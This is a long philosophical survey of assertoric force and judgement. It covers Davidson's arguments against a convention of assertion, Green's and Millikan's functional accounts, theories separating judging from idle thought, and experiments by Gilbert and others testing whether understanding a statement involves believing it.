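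Davidson thought the comparison between language and chess failed. Chess players must at least present themselves as wanting to win, the rules fully define winning, and people often want to win for its own sake. He could find nothing in language with all three features. Someone who asserts something presents herself as believing it, much as a chess player presents himself as wanting to win. But no rules settle what counts as asserting, and people always speak for some further purpose, such as warning a driver.

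### The actor and the fire

One of Davidson's arguments starts from the fact that people perform the same act with many kinds of sentence. Weiss (2002), in *Mood, force and convention*, gives "Did you notice that Joan was wearing her purple hat again?" as an assertion in the form of a question. Dummett's defenders can treat such cases as departures from the normal link between declarative sentences and assertion. Davidson answers that they must then explain why these uses are abnormal, and that how often they occur doesn't explain it. Pagin (2007), in *Supplement to Assertion*, similarly argues that a statistical correlation between the form of sentences and their force need not have a convention behind it, just as most drivers slow down on ice without any convention making them do so.

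Davidson's best-known argument concerns Frege's judgement stroke, his sign for asserting. Davidson thought that before inventing it, Frege should have asked why ordinary language didn't already have one. Suppose an actor is playing a scene with a fire in it. He shouts "Fire!" and points to the smoke as convincingly as he can. Then the theatre really catches fire, and he shouts the same words, but the audience stays seated. A spoken version of Frege's sign wouldn't save them, because the actor would have been using it since the scene began to play a character who is giving a real warning.

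Davidson rejected the reply that the stage itself suspends the convention of asserting. If it did, he argued, a sign could express the suspension, but no actor or director would ever use it. He did not deny that an assertion has to be recognisable. People make their intentions public all the time, but no convention guarantees that they will succeed. He remarked that a horse has four legs, but not by convention, and likewise a complete list of what an utterance needs to be an assertion would not have to consist of conventions.

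He added that there can be no conventional sign of sincerity, since every liar would use it. This is true, but it barely weakens Dummett's position. A convention of assertion has to exclude people who aren't speaking in earnest, such as actors and jokers. It doesn't have to exclude liars, because a liar who radios "The bridge is closed" has still asserted that the bridge is closed.

Even here Davidson claims too much. The stage and the curtain are part of the reason audiences don't take an actor's shout of "Fire!" as a real warning, and "Once upon a time" tells listeners that a story is beginning. A convention could hold by default and lapse in settings like these, and Dummett's version already made an exception for special contexts. But a playwright can imitate any sign that the performance has ended, including a theatre manager walking on and asking everyone to leave. So Davidson has shown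 that no conventional sign *guarantees* that an utterance is an assertion, but not that conventions do nothing to help hearers recognise one.

Two other defences of convention try to do without such a guarantee. Max Kölbel accepts that jokes can be assertions. In his example, a man tells a colleague over lunch that their stingy boss will now make everyone eat in the office and deduct the cost from their pay. The joke works best if the colleague believes it for a moment. Kölbel concludes that the man asserted it, and that the utterance only later came to count as a prank. Green replies that this view no longer explains the ordinary notion of assertion.

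The other defence is Petr Kotatko's, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*. He argues that convention and circumstances fix which intention a speaker *counts* as having, and that this, rather than her actual intention, determines what she has done. Otherwise, he thinks, language would lose its public character. His proposal is right about the clerk who fills in a closure form while thinking about lunch. But the encyclopedia objects that it is hard to say when a convention applies to a speaker without mentioning her state of mind. The actor's case raises another problem. When the fire is real, the audience still counts him as performing, so on Kotatko's view he has apparently not warned them of anything. This fits what the audience could have known, but it describes his action poorly.

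### Green's evolutionary account

Green agrees with Davidson that assertion doesn't depend on a convention, but he thinks it depends on history. He suggests that cultural evolution produced the practice of asserting because it helps people pass on information reliably. In cultural evolution, people learn behaviour from parents, siblings and unrelated members of their community, and improvements accumulate, so a practice can acquire a function without anyone designing it.

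The job explains why assertions come with standards. Green says that a speaker who asserts that the bridge is closed is liable to be right or wrong about it, is insincere if she doesn't believe it, and must give strong reasons if someone challenges her. A conjecture calls for weaker reasons, and a sheer guess makes the speaker liable only to be wrong. Commitment theories of assertion build on responsibilities of this kind. Green doubts that there has to be a single norm of assertion, such as "assert only what you know", because cultural evolution rarely produces precise rules.

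Green also argues that assertion does not need declarative sentences. Robert Stainton had suggested that full-blown stating came into existence with the declarative mood, and that this made lying possible. Green imagines people whose language, Phrasish, has phrases but no sentences. A horse has got loose, and a speaker who saw where it went says, "Behind the barn." If she saw it run into the woods, she is lying, so by Stainton's own test she has made a statement. Mark Jary responds that phrases people regularly used this way would become declarative forms. Green replies that if this were inevitable it would not be a convention, since conventions are arbitrary, just as a knife's sharp edge is not a convention because a knife needs one to cut.

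Green's account explains why hearers mostly believe what people tell them although there is no sign of sincerity, which Davidson's argument leaves puzzling. The practice has lasted only because it has passed on enough true information, and it can survive a fair number of liars and actors. But its history does not determine whether this actor, on this night, is asserting that there is a fire. To determine that, Green has to go back to overtness. The actor intends to make his belief manifest when the theatre is burning, but not when he is playing his part. This is the right result, but it comes from the actor's aims. Green meets Davidson's objection by giving up the idea that a convention settles individual cases.

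### Proper functions and alarm calls

Gunnison's prairie dogs call out when a predator approaches. The caller probably doesn't intend its neighbours to recognise its intention, and it certainly hasn't agreed on a code with them. Yet the call seems to be *about* the predator in a way that a rustle in the grass is not.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan explains such cases through *proper functions*. A thing's proper function is what it is for, as fixed by the history that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is the function. Similarly, prairie dogs give and heed alarm calls because earlier calls often enough coincided with predators and sent the listeners into their burrows. If a prairie dog calls when only a cloud is overhead, the call is a false alarm, even though the animal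 has done just what it always does.

Millikan treats human speech in a similar way. Speakers keep using declarative sentences, and hearers keep believing them, because this has often enough produced true beliefs useful to both. The function of these sentences is therefore to produce true beliefs in hearers. They have this function even when the speaker expects no one to believe them. The function of sperm is to reach an egg, though most never do, and Joan of Arc's sentence likewise keeps its function in front of judges who will not listen. Functions can come from learning and design as well as from selection, and perhaps also from the training of an AI system.

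Green objects to a different part of Millikan's theory, her idea of *natural conventions*, which are patterns that people copy because of the weight of precedent. She holds that when one person tells another something, convention requires the hearer to believe it, much as the conventions of chess require a player to get his king out of check. Green replies that no other response would work equally well. If hearers disbelieved what people told them, remained neutral, or scratched their left ears, speech would stop passing on information. Believing is therefore not arbitrary, and so not conventional. Similarly, he says that prairie dogs' having a system of alarm calls is not a convention, but that the differences between colonies' dialects may be, as long as differences in function don't fully explain them. This criticism seems right, and it doesn't affect Millikan's account of proper functions.

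The function account has difficulty distinguishing claims from commands. A prairie dog that dives into its burrow has responded properly whether we translate the call as "There's a coyote" or "Hide!" Millikan accepts that simple signals both describe a situation and direct a response. If so, selection gives the call a force, but not a specifically assertoric one. By contrast, a driver who hears that the bridge is closed can take the northern road, cancel the trip or warn a friend, depending on what she wants. Perhaps a signal has assertoric force only if its receivers can use it in such varied ways.

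The account also applies more easily to types of signal than to individual ones. The rusty "Bridge closed" sign in the ditch belongs to a type whose function is to tell drivers about closures, so if function alone determined force, the sign would still be making its claim. An actor's lines raise the same problem because they are ordinary declarative sentences. Millikan can distinguish a sentence's function from a particular speaker's purpose in using it. But then the speaker's purpose decides the individual case, as it does for Green.

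### Pictures borrow their content as well

One objection to the argument from varied use is that a picture's content can vary between uses, as its force can. The argument keeps the drawing the same and concludes that whatever varies must come from outside it. Gregory, in *Pictures, Propositions, and Predicates*, discusses a photograph from the 1890s of a train on a railway line at Duncannon. A lawyer could produce it in court to show that a train was on that line at a particular time. Somebody else could use the same print to show how things supposedly looked near Macclesfield on another day. The photograph represents Duncannon in one use and Macclesfield in the other, so by the argument's reasoning its content must also come from outside. The argument would then fail to separate force from content, and would show only that pictures depend on people for both.

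We can repair the argument by keeping the content the same as well. Suppose the prosecutor holds up the photograph to show what Duncannon looked like at noon on the day of the accident. The defence lawyer then holds it up and says, "Suppose, for the sake of argument, that it did look like this." Both use the photograph to represent the same place, time and train, but only the prosecutor is making a claim. So the content of a picture does not fix its force. This is Frege's point about suppositions, applied to a photograph instead of a clause.

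Gregory's account of pictures gives a further reason to doubt that they make claims by themselves. He thinks that the basic content of a photograph is only that things look a certain way from some viewpoint or other. Someone who arrives late in court can grasp this content from a lawyer's photograph before learning which place and time the lawyer has in mind. Gregory compares it to the predicate "is red", which is accurate of some things and inaccurate of others but is not true or false on its own. If he is right, a picture offers nothing that could be true, and nobody can use it to make a claim, until somebody connects it with a particular viewpoint.

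Tim Crane had gone further, arguing that nobody can assert anything with a picture without adding non-pictorial symbols, such as a caption. Gregory is not convinced. If the conversation has already made clear which viewpoint is in question, holding up the picture may be enough, as it seems to be for the road worker with her sketch. He also warns against drawing conclusions about content from what people can assert. Suppose someone uses "Fred" as a name for the proposition that 2 + 2 = 4. Fred is a proposition, but saying "Fred" out of the blue asserts nothing because names are not suited to making assertions.

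The repair answers only part of the objection. Pictures and written sentences mean what they do because people make and use them, so it is not surprising that their force depends on people too. This does not show that a thing needs a user for its force if it has its content without one, and many philosophers think that thoughts and experiences have their content without a user.

### Thoughts have no author

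The driver who believes that the bridge is closed did not produce this belief for an audience. If he were his own audience, Grice's conditions would require him to intend himself to believe that the bridge is closed, partly because he recognised that he intended it. But recognising his own intention gives him no reason to believe anything about the bridge. Conventions don't explain the force of judgement either. The castaway who finds her rope bridge cut judges that it no longer holds, and she has never shared a convention with anyone. Someone who thinks that all judgement depends on a social practice will reject this description of her, but he needs an argument for that view, and the varied uses of drawings don't provide one.

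The argument from varied use is harder to apply to mental images than to drawings. Anyone can check that a drawing on the table hasn't changed. A person can picture the closed bridge while remembering yesterday's drive, planning tomorrow's or daydreaming, but there is no similar way to check that the same image occurs in all three. Seeing the bridge may also differ from picturing it in what is presented. According to *Image Content*, perceptual experience presents a state of affairs as occurring here and now, while memory and sensory imaging do not. If so, the difference between seeing and picturing may lie within the states themselves, and premise 2 would be false of them.

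Talk of "using" a mental image is also misleading, because it suggests that someone inside the head looks at the image and decides what to do with it. If this inner user must judge the image accurate before it can count as a belief, we have explained one judgement by another.

Proper functions apply more easily to mental states, since they require neither an author nor a convention. The mechanisms that form beliefs may have been selected because they produced states that matched the surroundings and so helped creatures act successfully. On this view, the driver's thought that the bridge is closed has assertoric force because of what such states are for and what they do in his mind. He takes the northern road because of it, and it explains his surprise if he sees cars crossing the river. A daydream with the same content would do neither. But the planner's supposition in the emergency drill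 also guides her reasoning, and she sends her imaginary ambulances north because of it. So defenders of the function account still have to explain which role in a mind amounts to taking a thought to be true.

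## What separates judging from idly thinking?

A driver sees no oncoming traffic and judges that the bridge is closed. The same thought occurs to his half-asleep passenger, but she takes no view on whether it is true. If the bridge is open, he has made a mistake and she hasn't. Neither is addressing anyone or following a convention, so the difference must lie in their minds. Philosophers have looked for it in how the thought feels, in a basic act of acceptance, in what the thought does, and in whether it aims at truth.

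### Why a second thought does not help

The driver's judgement can't be explained by adding a further thought, that his first thought is true, because the passenger could think "it is true that the bridge is closed" just as idly. We could require the driver to *judge* the further thought, but we would then have to explain that judgement too. Adding a third thought, that the second is true, or any number of others wouldn't help, because the passenger could have them all without judging anything.

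*Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a Harvard University course handout, attributes a related argument to the philosopher J. David Velleman. If believing something always required a separate belief that it is true, every believer would need infinitely many mental representations. If the second belief is not separate from the first, mentioning it explains nothing.

Franz Brentano (1838–1917) also denied that taking something to be true is a matter of ascribing truth to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano's Theory of Judgement* (2000), he held that someone who makes a judgement will also acknowledge its truth when asked. On this view, the thought about truth comes after the judgement, so it cannot be what makes it a judgement.

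These arguments show that judging doesn't differ from idly thinking by having more content, but something other than content could still be added. Suppose a clerk stamps "TRUE" on some of the cards in a filing cabinet, and the depot routes its lorries using only the stamped cards. The stamp determines which cards the depot uses, but a green dot would work as well as the word "TRUE". A mind might mark some of its thoughts in a similar way, and the mark would make them judgements because of its effects rather than its meaning.

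### Hume and the vivid novel

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that a believed idea feels different from an idle one. In *Of the nature of the idea or belief*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he imagined someone telling him that Caesar died in his bed. Hume understood the claim and formed the same ideas as the speaker but did not believe it, so the difference had to lie in how the ideas were conceived. He held at the time that two ideas of one object can differ only in "force and vivacity", as a shade of colour can become brighter without becoming another shade. He therefore defined belief as "a lively idea related to or associated with a present impression". In the driver's case, the impression is his view of the empty road, which enlivens the associated idea of a closed bridge.

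Hume gave the example of a book that one person reads as a romance and another as true history. Both get the same ideas in the same order, but he claimed that the second reader pictures the characters and events more vividly. This is hard to accept. Jacovides points out in *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* (2024) that most of us imagine Dracula biting Lucy more vividly than we believe that Dover is the capital of Delaware.

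Jacovides argues that the vividness of poetry made Hume revise his theory of belief. In the *Appendix* to the *Treatise*, Hume admitted that ideas of the same object can differ in feeling in ways other than vivacity. In Jacovides's terms, Hume separated the brightness of mental imagery from a special feeling of conviction, which a dull belief has and a gripping story lacks. Hume's best example is a person who has forgotten an event that a friend is describing to her. She follows the description without remembering the event, then suddenly remembers it. The ideas are the same, but they feel different and she now believes them.

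The revised theory fits more cases but is less informative about them. Hume tried "firmness", "solidity" and "steadiness" as names for the feeling, and concluded that its proper name is "belief". He added that it gives ideas more weight in our thinking and makes them govern our actions. It is then unclear whether the feeling or its effects make something a belief. Suppose a friend whom the driver trusts tells him that the bridge has reopened. He drives across without hesitation, though the thought of the barrier still comes to him with its old feeling of conviction. It seems more natural to say that he believes the bridge is open and has a stubborn feeling than that he believes it is closed. If so, the feeling is usually a sign of judgement but isn't what makes something a judgement.

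### Brentano's basic act

Brentano rejected any explanation of judgement in terms of strength, content or effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to doubt that judgements and mere *presentations*, in which we have something before the mind, lie on a single scale of strength. Convictions vary in strength and sensations vary in intensity, but these are different kinds of degree. Content could not be the difference either, since the same object is before the mind whether someone affirms it, denies it or wonders about it.

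The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain held that beliefs are the ideas that dispose us to act. John Stuart Mill replied that such a disposition needs a basis, so an idea that moves people to act must differ in itself, not only in its effects, from one that doesn't. Brentano agreed with Mill and concluded that judging is a basic kind of mental act, in which the mind acknowledges or rejects what it has before it.

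Frege held that judging is recognising the truth of a thought, and like Brentano he refused to break the act down further. But Brentano counted rejection as a second basic act, whereas Frege took rejecting a thought to be judging that its negation is true. They also disagreed about what the mind acknowledges. For Frege it is a thought, but Brentano, at least in his early work, would have said that the driver acknowledges a closed bridge, not a proposition about one. Both theories avoid the regress, because acknowledging something doesn't mean having another thought about it.

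But Mill's argument supports less than Brentano thought. Glass breaks easily because of how its molecules hold together, and nobody infers that it has a basic quality of brittleness. Similarly, the driver's belief may move him because of some arrangement in his brain that would mean nothing apart from its connections. Treating judgement as an unanalysable act also fails to explain why accepting that the bridge is closed would send anyone down the northern road, or why seeing cars cross it would make them stop accepting that. Brentano could reply that explanations have to stop somewhere, but this is an early place to stop, because these effects seem to be much of what we mean by taking something to be true.

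### What a judgement does

Functional accounts begin with these effects. Dorsch (2016), in *The Phenomenology of Attitudes and the Salience of Rational Role and Determination*, describes three ways judgements normally involve evidence. The driver's judgement rests on evidence, the empty road. It is sensitive to new evidence, since he would drop it if he saw a bus come over the river. It also provides evidence for other conclusions, for example that the ferry will be full. A functional account usually adds that the judgement, together with what he wants, guides what he does.

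Some judgements don't fit this pattern. In one of Dorsch's examples, a fit of jealousy makes a man judge that a rival he has never met is mean. This is a bad judgement, but still a judgement, even though it doesn't rest on evidence, may not change in response to it, and supports no further conclusions. A functional account must therefore define judgements by what they normally do, or by their proper function, rather than by what each one does on every occasion.

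Velleman argues that imagination can guide action, as belief does. The Harvard University handout describes his example of a girl who imagines that she is an elephant beside a pail of water. Her arm is her trunk and a chair is the pail, and she reaches towards the chair to drink. Velleman rejects the explanation that she believes elephants drink this way and wants to act like one, because it makes her a detached impersonator when she has really entered into the game. That explanation also makes it puzzling that children pretend better than adults, though they are worse at telling fact from fiction. Another of his examples, from Hume, is a man hanging high up in a metal cage who knows that he is safe but imagines falling and clings to the bars.

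Velleman concludes that believing, assuming and imagining are all ways of regarding something as true, in the sense that each disposes us to behave in ways that would satisfy our desires or wishes if that thing were true. He calls this general attitude "acceptance", so in his usage, unlike Brentano's, we can accept something without judging it true.

O'Brien, in *Imagination and the Motivational View of Belief*, replies that being disposed to behave as if something were true is not a single motivational role. The elephant game seems to support this, since if the girl gets thirsty she will go to the kitchen and not to the chair. The handout raises a similar worry about an adult who imagines a bear on the table but does not run away. Velleman answers that her belief that there is no bear counteracts the imagining. But if beliefs and imaginings had the same dispositions, he could not explain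 why she acts on the belief rather than the imagining.

Even if Velleman were right about action, the rest of the role would still distinguish the two. The girl doesn't infer that a zoo has lost an elephant, and she doesn't stop playing when she notices that she has no trunk.

### An aim at truth

Velleman holds that to believe something is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* explains that the idea of an aim is meant to capture how belief is tied to truth more closely than imagining is, but less closely than knowledge, since beliefs can be false. The aim may be a person's intention, but most beliefs form without one, so the aim more often belongs to a cognitive system that evolution or education has shaped to produce true beliefs.

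Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, argue that when someone affirms something in their head, it is a judgement only if they are trying to get the truth right. People can also affirm things to tell themselves a story or try out a conjecture. In an example from *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment*, someone tells himself "it wasn't my fault" to feel better, knowing that it was, so he affirms it without judging it to be true.

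Shah and Velleman's main evidence comes from deliberation. If the driver wonders whether to believe the depot's report, all he can do is find out whether the bridge is closed. If the planner wonders whether to *suppose* that it is closed, learning that it is open need not settle the question. Shah and Velleman don't think the influence of evidence on belief is enough to explain why people deliberating about whether to believe something consider only whether it is true, since wishful thinking influences belief too. They therefore hold that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and that people apply this standard in such deliberation.

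There are several counterexamples to the claim that an aim at truth turns acceptance into belief. In one from the Harvard University handout, a history teacher asks a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil's imagining aims at truth but is still only imagining. Velleman might say that the pupil is only forming mental pictures and so isn't accepting anything. But suppose the emergency planner has instructions to base her drill on today's real closures. She supposes that the bridge is closed only because it really is closed, and her supposition doesn't involve mental pictures. She also believes that the bridge is closed, but the supposition is separate from that belief and ends with the drill.

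Guesses raise a similar problem, because a quiz contestant who guesses is trying to get the answer right. Dorsch, in *Judging and the Scope of Mental Agency*, says that a guess, unlike a judgement, comes from choosing among answers when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. If that is right, guesses and judgements differ in how evidence bears on them, not in whether the person is aiming at the truth. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* argues more generally that evidence constrains belief without giving it an aim.

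The handout also describes creatures that came into existence fifteen years ago without evolution or design. They seem to have beliefs, although nothing shaped their minds for truth. Velleman could insist that they have none, and anyone who defines belief by its proper function must either agree or base that function on something other than a long history.

### Supposing at will

We can suppose almost anything at will, but we cannot judge at will. Dorsch asks readers to suppose that Goethe once visited Stoos, a Swiss village, and then to *judge* that he did. They can easily suppose it, but they cannot judge it without something like a biography of Goethe to provide evidence or a drug to induce the judgement.

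Hume used the fact that we can't believe at will against the view that belief is an extra idea. If it were, he argued in the Appendix, we could believe whatever we pleased, since we can combine our ideas however we please. The same fact counts against his own early theory that belief is a vivid idea, because people can often make a mental image brighter by trying.

If judging involves an aim at truth, that would explain why anyone who deliberately sets out to form a judgement has to go by the evidence, since they must be trying to form it only if it is true. Dorsch objects that people sometimes form judgements deliberately without this aim. He borrows an example from David Papineau of an elderly man who avoids all evidence about his risk of cancer so that he can go on thinking it is low. Somebody else might visit a hypnotist to bring a judgement about. Dorsch argues that these people are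 still acting when they form their judgements, because bringing about a judgement by taking a drug is as much an action as getting a letter delivered by posting it. His examples refute the explanation if the aim has to be the person's own, but they count less against it if the aim can belong to a cognitive system, since the elderly man's mind may still respond to whatever evidence he lets in.

Dorsch looks for the explanation in experience. He thinks a judgement feels as if evidence has determined it, while a supposition feels as if it comes straight from our choice. That feeling of choice includes being aware of nothing else that determines the result. So no thought can feel both ways, and nothing we produced simply by choosing could feel like a judgement.

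People normally take their judgements to be reasonable, and Dorsch argues by elimination that they must feel this. They are unlikely to infer it from a theory of evidence, because small children also take their judgements to be reasonable and could hardly make such an inference. He also argues that a mechanism that simply produced the opinion on demand would be hard to explain.

But he accepts that the feeling can be wrong, as when a drug has caused the judgement. He also suggests that the two feelings may exclude each other because evidence and direct choice cannot both determine the same thought. If so, the feeling does not explain most of the difference between judging and idly thinking. A driver offered a thousand pounds to judge that the bridge is closed could not do so on the spot, however judging felt, because the money is not evidence about the bridge.

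### A proof, a wandering mind and a hypothesis

To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, a mathematician begins by supposing that it is. Hume held that nobody can conceive anything contrary to a demonstration, which would leave her with nothing to suppose. Brentano can say that she has the thought without acknowledging it, but the same is true of someone who has the thought idly. A functional account can describe how she uses the supposition. She treats it as a premise, as she would a judgement, but what she derives from it holds only within the proof, and she keeps it although she expects it to be false. Shah and Velleman can add that she adopted it because it was useful, not because it was true.

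Junker (2025) argues in *How We Think* that mind-wandering, which seems to be the clearest case of idle thought, is a guided form of learning that can lead to conclusions about what is the case or what to do. Suppose a woman's thoughts wander from the weather to her sister to the bridge as she washes up. It strikes her that she hasn't heard a lorry all morning, so the bridge must be closed. Her thought about the bridge was idle a moment ago, and now she is planning to leave early. Hume's theory fits the sudden change in how the thought feels, and a functional account fits the change in her plans. She wasn't trying to find anything out, so if her thought aimed at truth, she didn't intend it to. Her idle thoughts also came unbidden, so a thought can be involuntary without being a judgement.

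A working hypothesis is harder to classify. A dispatcher whose lorries are late adopts the hypothesis that the bridge is closed. She works out what would follow, phones someone who lives by the river, and will give up the hypothesis if he can see traffic. So she uses it as a premise, acts on it and would revise it in response to evidence, and she adopted it to find out the truth. But she acts on it mostly by testing it, and she wouldn't yet tell a customer that the bridge is closed. She also keeps it because it is worth testing, though the evidence doesn't settle whether it is true. On a functional account, it can gradually become a belief as she relies on it for more purposes. Brentano would have to say that she acknowledged it at some particular moment. The gradual account seems more realistic, since she probably couldn't say when she made up her mind.

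### Force in the state, not in the content

None of the four theories makes force part of what the driver thinks. Hume's feeling and Brentano's acknowledgement would belong to his thought considered by itself, whereas a functional role depends on the rest of his mind. But a thought can have force because of its role without anybody using it, whereas the clerk had to use her drawing to give it force. Similarly, a girder bears a load because of its place in a bridge, and would bear none if it were lying in a yard. The girder itself still bears the load, and nobody has to keep deciding that it should.

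If an aim at truth is what makes a state a judgement, that aim cannot be the thinker's intention. Someone who intends to accept that the bridge is closed only if it is true must judge whether it is true before she can carry out her intention. If the aim belongs to a cognitive system instead, the theory comes close to a functional account that includes responsiveness to evidence. Shah and Velleman present their standard of correctness as part of the *concept* of belief, but they accept that people can form beliefs without using that concept. The standard may explain how people deliberate, but it cannot be what gives force to every belief.

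This leaves a functional account as the best of the four. A thought has assertoric force when it normally responds to evidence and its owner can use it as a premise in whatever they are thinking about or doing. On this account, a thought might start out idle and gain this role later, or have it from the start and lose it only when something counts against it, as in Spinoza's example of the boy and the winged horse.

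## Does understanding a statement already involve believing it?

A driver gets a text message that reads "The bridge is closed." According to René Descartes, he first understands the message without taking a view on it, and then accepts or rejects it. Baruch Spinoza thought that to understand an idea is already to accept it, so on his view the driver believes that the bridge is closed as soon as he understands the message. If he then remembers that the sender likes practical jokes, he has to take a further step to reject it. The psychologists Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested the two views in a series of experiments, reported in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*.

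Descartes also made the separate claim that we can give or withhold assent at will. The driver could understand the message before believing it and still have no choice about what to believe, because the evidence might settle the matter for him. So people's inability to judge at will does not count against Descartes's view that understanding comes before believing.

The American psychologist and philosopher William James held, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), that people believe any idea that nothing contradicts. He imagined a newborn mind whose only experience is of a lighted candle. It has nothing to compare the candle with, so it cannot treat the candle as imaginary. James's claim is weaker than the one that Gilbert and colleagues attribute to Spinoza. If the driver has just crossed the bridge, he already knows something that contradicts the message, so James can say that the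 driver never believes it, while on the Spinozan model he believes it for a moment.

### Default force without force in the content

Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library that marks its books as fiction or non-fiction. A Cartesian librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction, so an untagged book is unclassified. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction. This saves a lot of work if most of the books are non-fiction, but a new novel looks like non-fiction until someone reads and tags it.

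The comparison shows how thoughts could have force by default even if their contents have none. An untagged book counts as non-fiction because of the librarian's rule about blank spines, and the same book could be unclassified in the Cartesian library. A Spinozan can therefore agree with Frege that the content "the bridge is closed" has no force, and reject Hanks's view that it includes a commitment. But the Spinozan disagrees with Frege about minds, holding that a thought has force when it first occurs to someone and loses that force if the person disbelieves it.

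Embedded clauses are a problem for the strongest version of the view, that understanding a clause means believing it. Someone who reads "If the bridge is closed, the ferry runs" has to understand both clauses, so on this view she would briefly believe that the bridge is closed, as would someone who reads "The bridge is not closed." A Spinozan can accept this odd result or hold that people accept only whole statements by default. Gilbert and colleagues used free-standing statements, so their results don't show which option is right.

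### What happens when readers are interrupted

The Spinozan and Cartesian models make the same predictions about a reader who has time to finish assessing a statement, and differ only about one who is interrupted. Suppose she reads a statement, learns that it is false, and is distracted before she can use this information. On the Spinozan model, she has accepted the statement and not yet rejected it, so she should later call it true. If she had instead learned that the statement was true, the interruption should do no harm, because she had already accepted it. On the Cartesian model, accepting and rejecting are two outcomes of a single assessment, so interruption should affect true and false statements alike.

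In the first experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas thought they were learning words of the Hopi language. A computer showed them 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was nonsense, so the students could not use prior knowledge to judge whether the statement was true. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the word appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. Later the students saw the statements again as questions and could answer "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

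In the second experiment, twenty students watched videotapes of smiling men and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending. The interrupting task was harder because the students had to decide whether a tone was high or low. The percentages of correct answers in the two experiments were as follows.

| Material | Feedback | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | True | 55% | 58% |
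| Invented words | False | 55% | 35% |
| Smiling faces | True | 60% | 65% |
| Smiling faces | False | 65% | 35% |

The Spinozan model predicts this pattern, but the data are thin. Each student saw only two interrupted falsehoods in each experiment. In the vocabulary experiment, correct answers about falsehoods fell by 20 percentage points, but the share of falsehoods that students called "true" rose by only 12, from 21% to 33%. That rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The rest of the drop went to "no information" and "never seen", as one might expect if some students had been left with no view.

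In the experiment with faces, the students sometimes learned that a smile was false *before* they saw it, but this made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot choose to start out sceptical. That is a strong conclusion to draw from finding no difference among the 18 students whose data they analysed.

In a third experiment, which involved no interruptions, thirty students learned facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, such as that glarks have white fur. They then saw true and false statements about glarks, and either judged each one or just read it quickly. They correctly judged 83.1% of false statements they had not seen before, but only 75.5% of those they had speed-read about ten seconds earlier. For true statements, speed-reading raised their accuracy from 91.6% to 95.9%. So just reading a statement made students more likely to call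 it true.

Familiarity might explain this, because people tend to find repeated statements more believable. Gilbert and colleagues point out that students who had judged a false statement the first time did better the second time, although they had seen it just as often. But those students could remember their earlier judgement, which may have outweighed any effect of familiarity.

### Guessing and forgetting

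Gilbert and colleagues tested whether the interrupted students had forgotten the false statements and guessed "true". They included questions about statements that the students had never seen. Students mistook 8% of these for false statements and 3% for true ones, so they tended to guess "false" when they had no information. Interruption also didn't make them forget having seen a statement. They answered "never seen" to 9% of the interrupted statements and 8% of the others.

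Participants might instead have remembered the statement but not the feedback, and guessed "true" because they were unsure. If so, they should have hesitated. But they were, if anything, quicker to call an interrupted falsehood true (about 3.4 seconds) than to make the same mistake about an uninterrupted one (about 4.0 seconds). This is reasonable evidence against conscious guessing, but weaker evidence about what they believed when they first read the statement, because people can be confident of something they have misremembered. Someone who remembers "a twyrin is a doctor" but forgets the word "false" may assume the statement was true, since most of what people tell each other is.

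### Sentencing on false evidence

In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) studied how people use false information as well as how they remember it. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in numbers that crawled across the screen.

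The online essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* reports that distracted participants recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when they made it seem worse. Undistracted participants recommended an average of 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively. In another experiment, false information also swayed people who formed an opinion of a college student under time pressure. Marsh and Yang (2017) take the crime-report results as evidence that not believing a falsehood requires an active second step, which distraction can disrupt.

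But distraction may not matter. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) had 74 students in Brussels listen to a man and a woman take turns reading adapted versions of the crime reports. The students knew that one voice gave only true information and that the other gave false information taken from unrelated cases. Half of them also had to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. False statements that made a crime sound worse led to harsher judgements, and the effect was about as large among students who weren't counting. The researchers calculated that 12 participants would have been enough to detect a difference as large as the one found in 1993. A second experiment, with written reports much like the originals, led to the same conclusion.

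These results suggest that people are even more inclined to accept false information than the 1993 experiment implied. But they also weaken the argument for the Spinozan explanation, which relied on the idea that distraction stops people from completing a second step. A Spinozan could say that the second step is so hard that people often fail at it even without distraction, while a Cartesian could say that the students assessed each statement correctly when they heard it and later forgot which voice had said it.

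### Falsehoods that tell the reader something

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, suspected that the original results arose because the statements were uninformative when false. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, for example, tells a reader almost nothing, since a twyrin could still be anything else. She can only remember the statement along with the fact that it is false, and she may forget that it is false. But if she learns that it is false that a man owns a television, she can picture an unusual, perhaps bookish man, and remember that instead.

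In one experiment, 20 Princeton students saw faces with statements marked true or false, sometimes followed by a tone that they had to classify. This interruption again led them to remember false statements as true, but only for statements that were uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast".

This shows that interrupted falsehoods don't always end up as beliefs. But the students could still have believed them for a moment, because each face and statement stayed on the screen for four seconds before the tone. Perhaps they accepted the informative falsehoods too, and found them easier to reject in that time.

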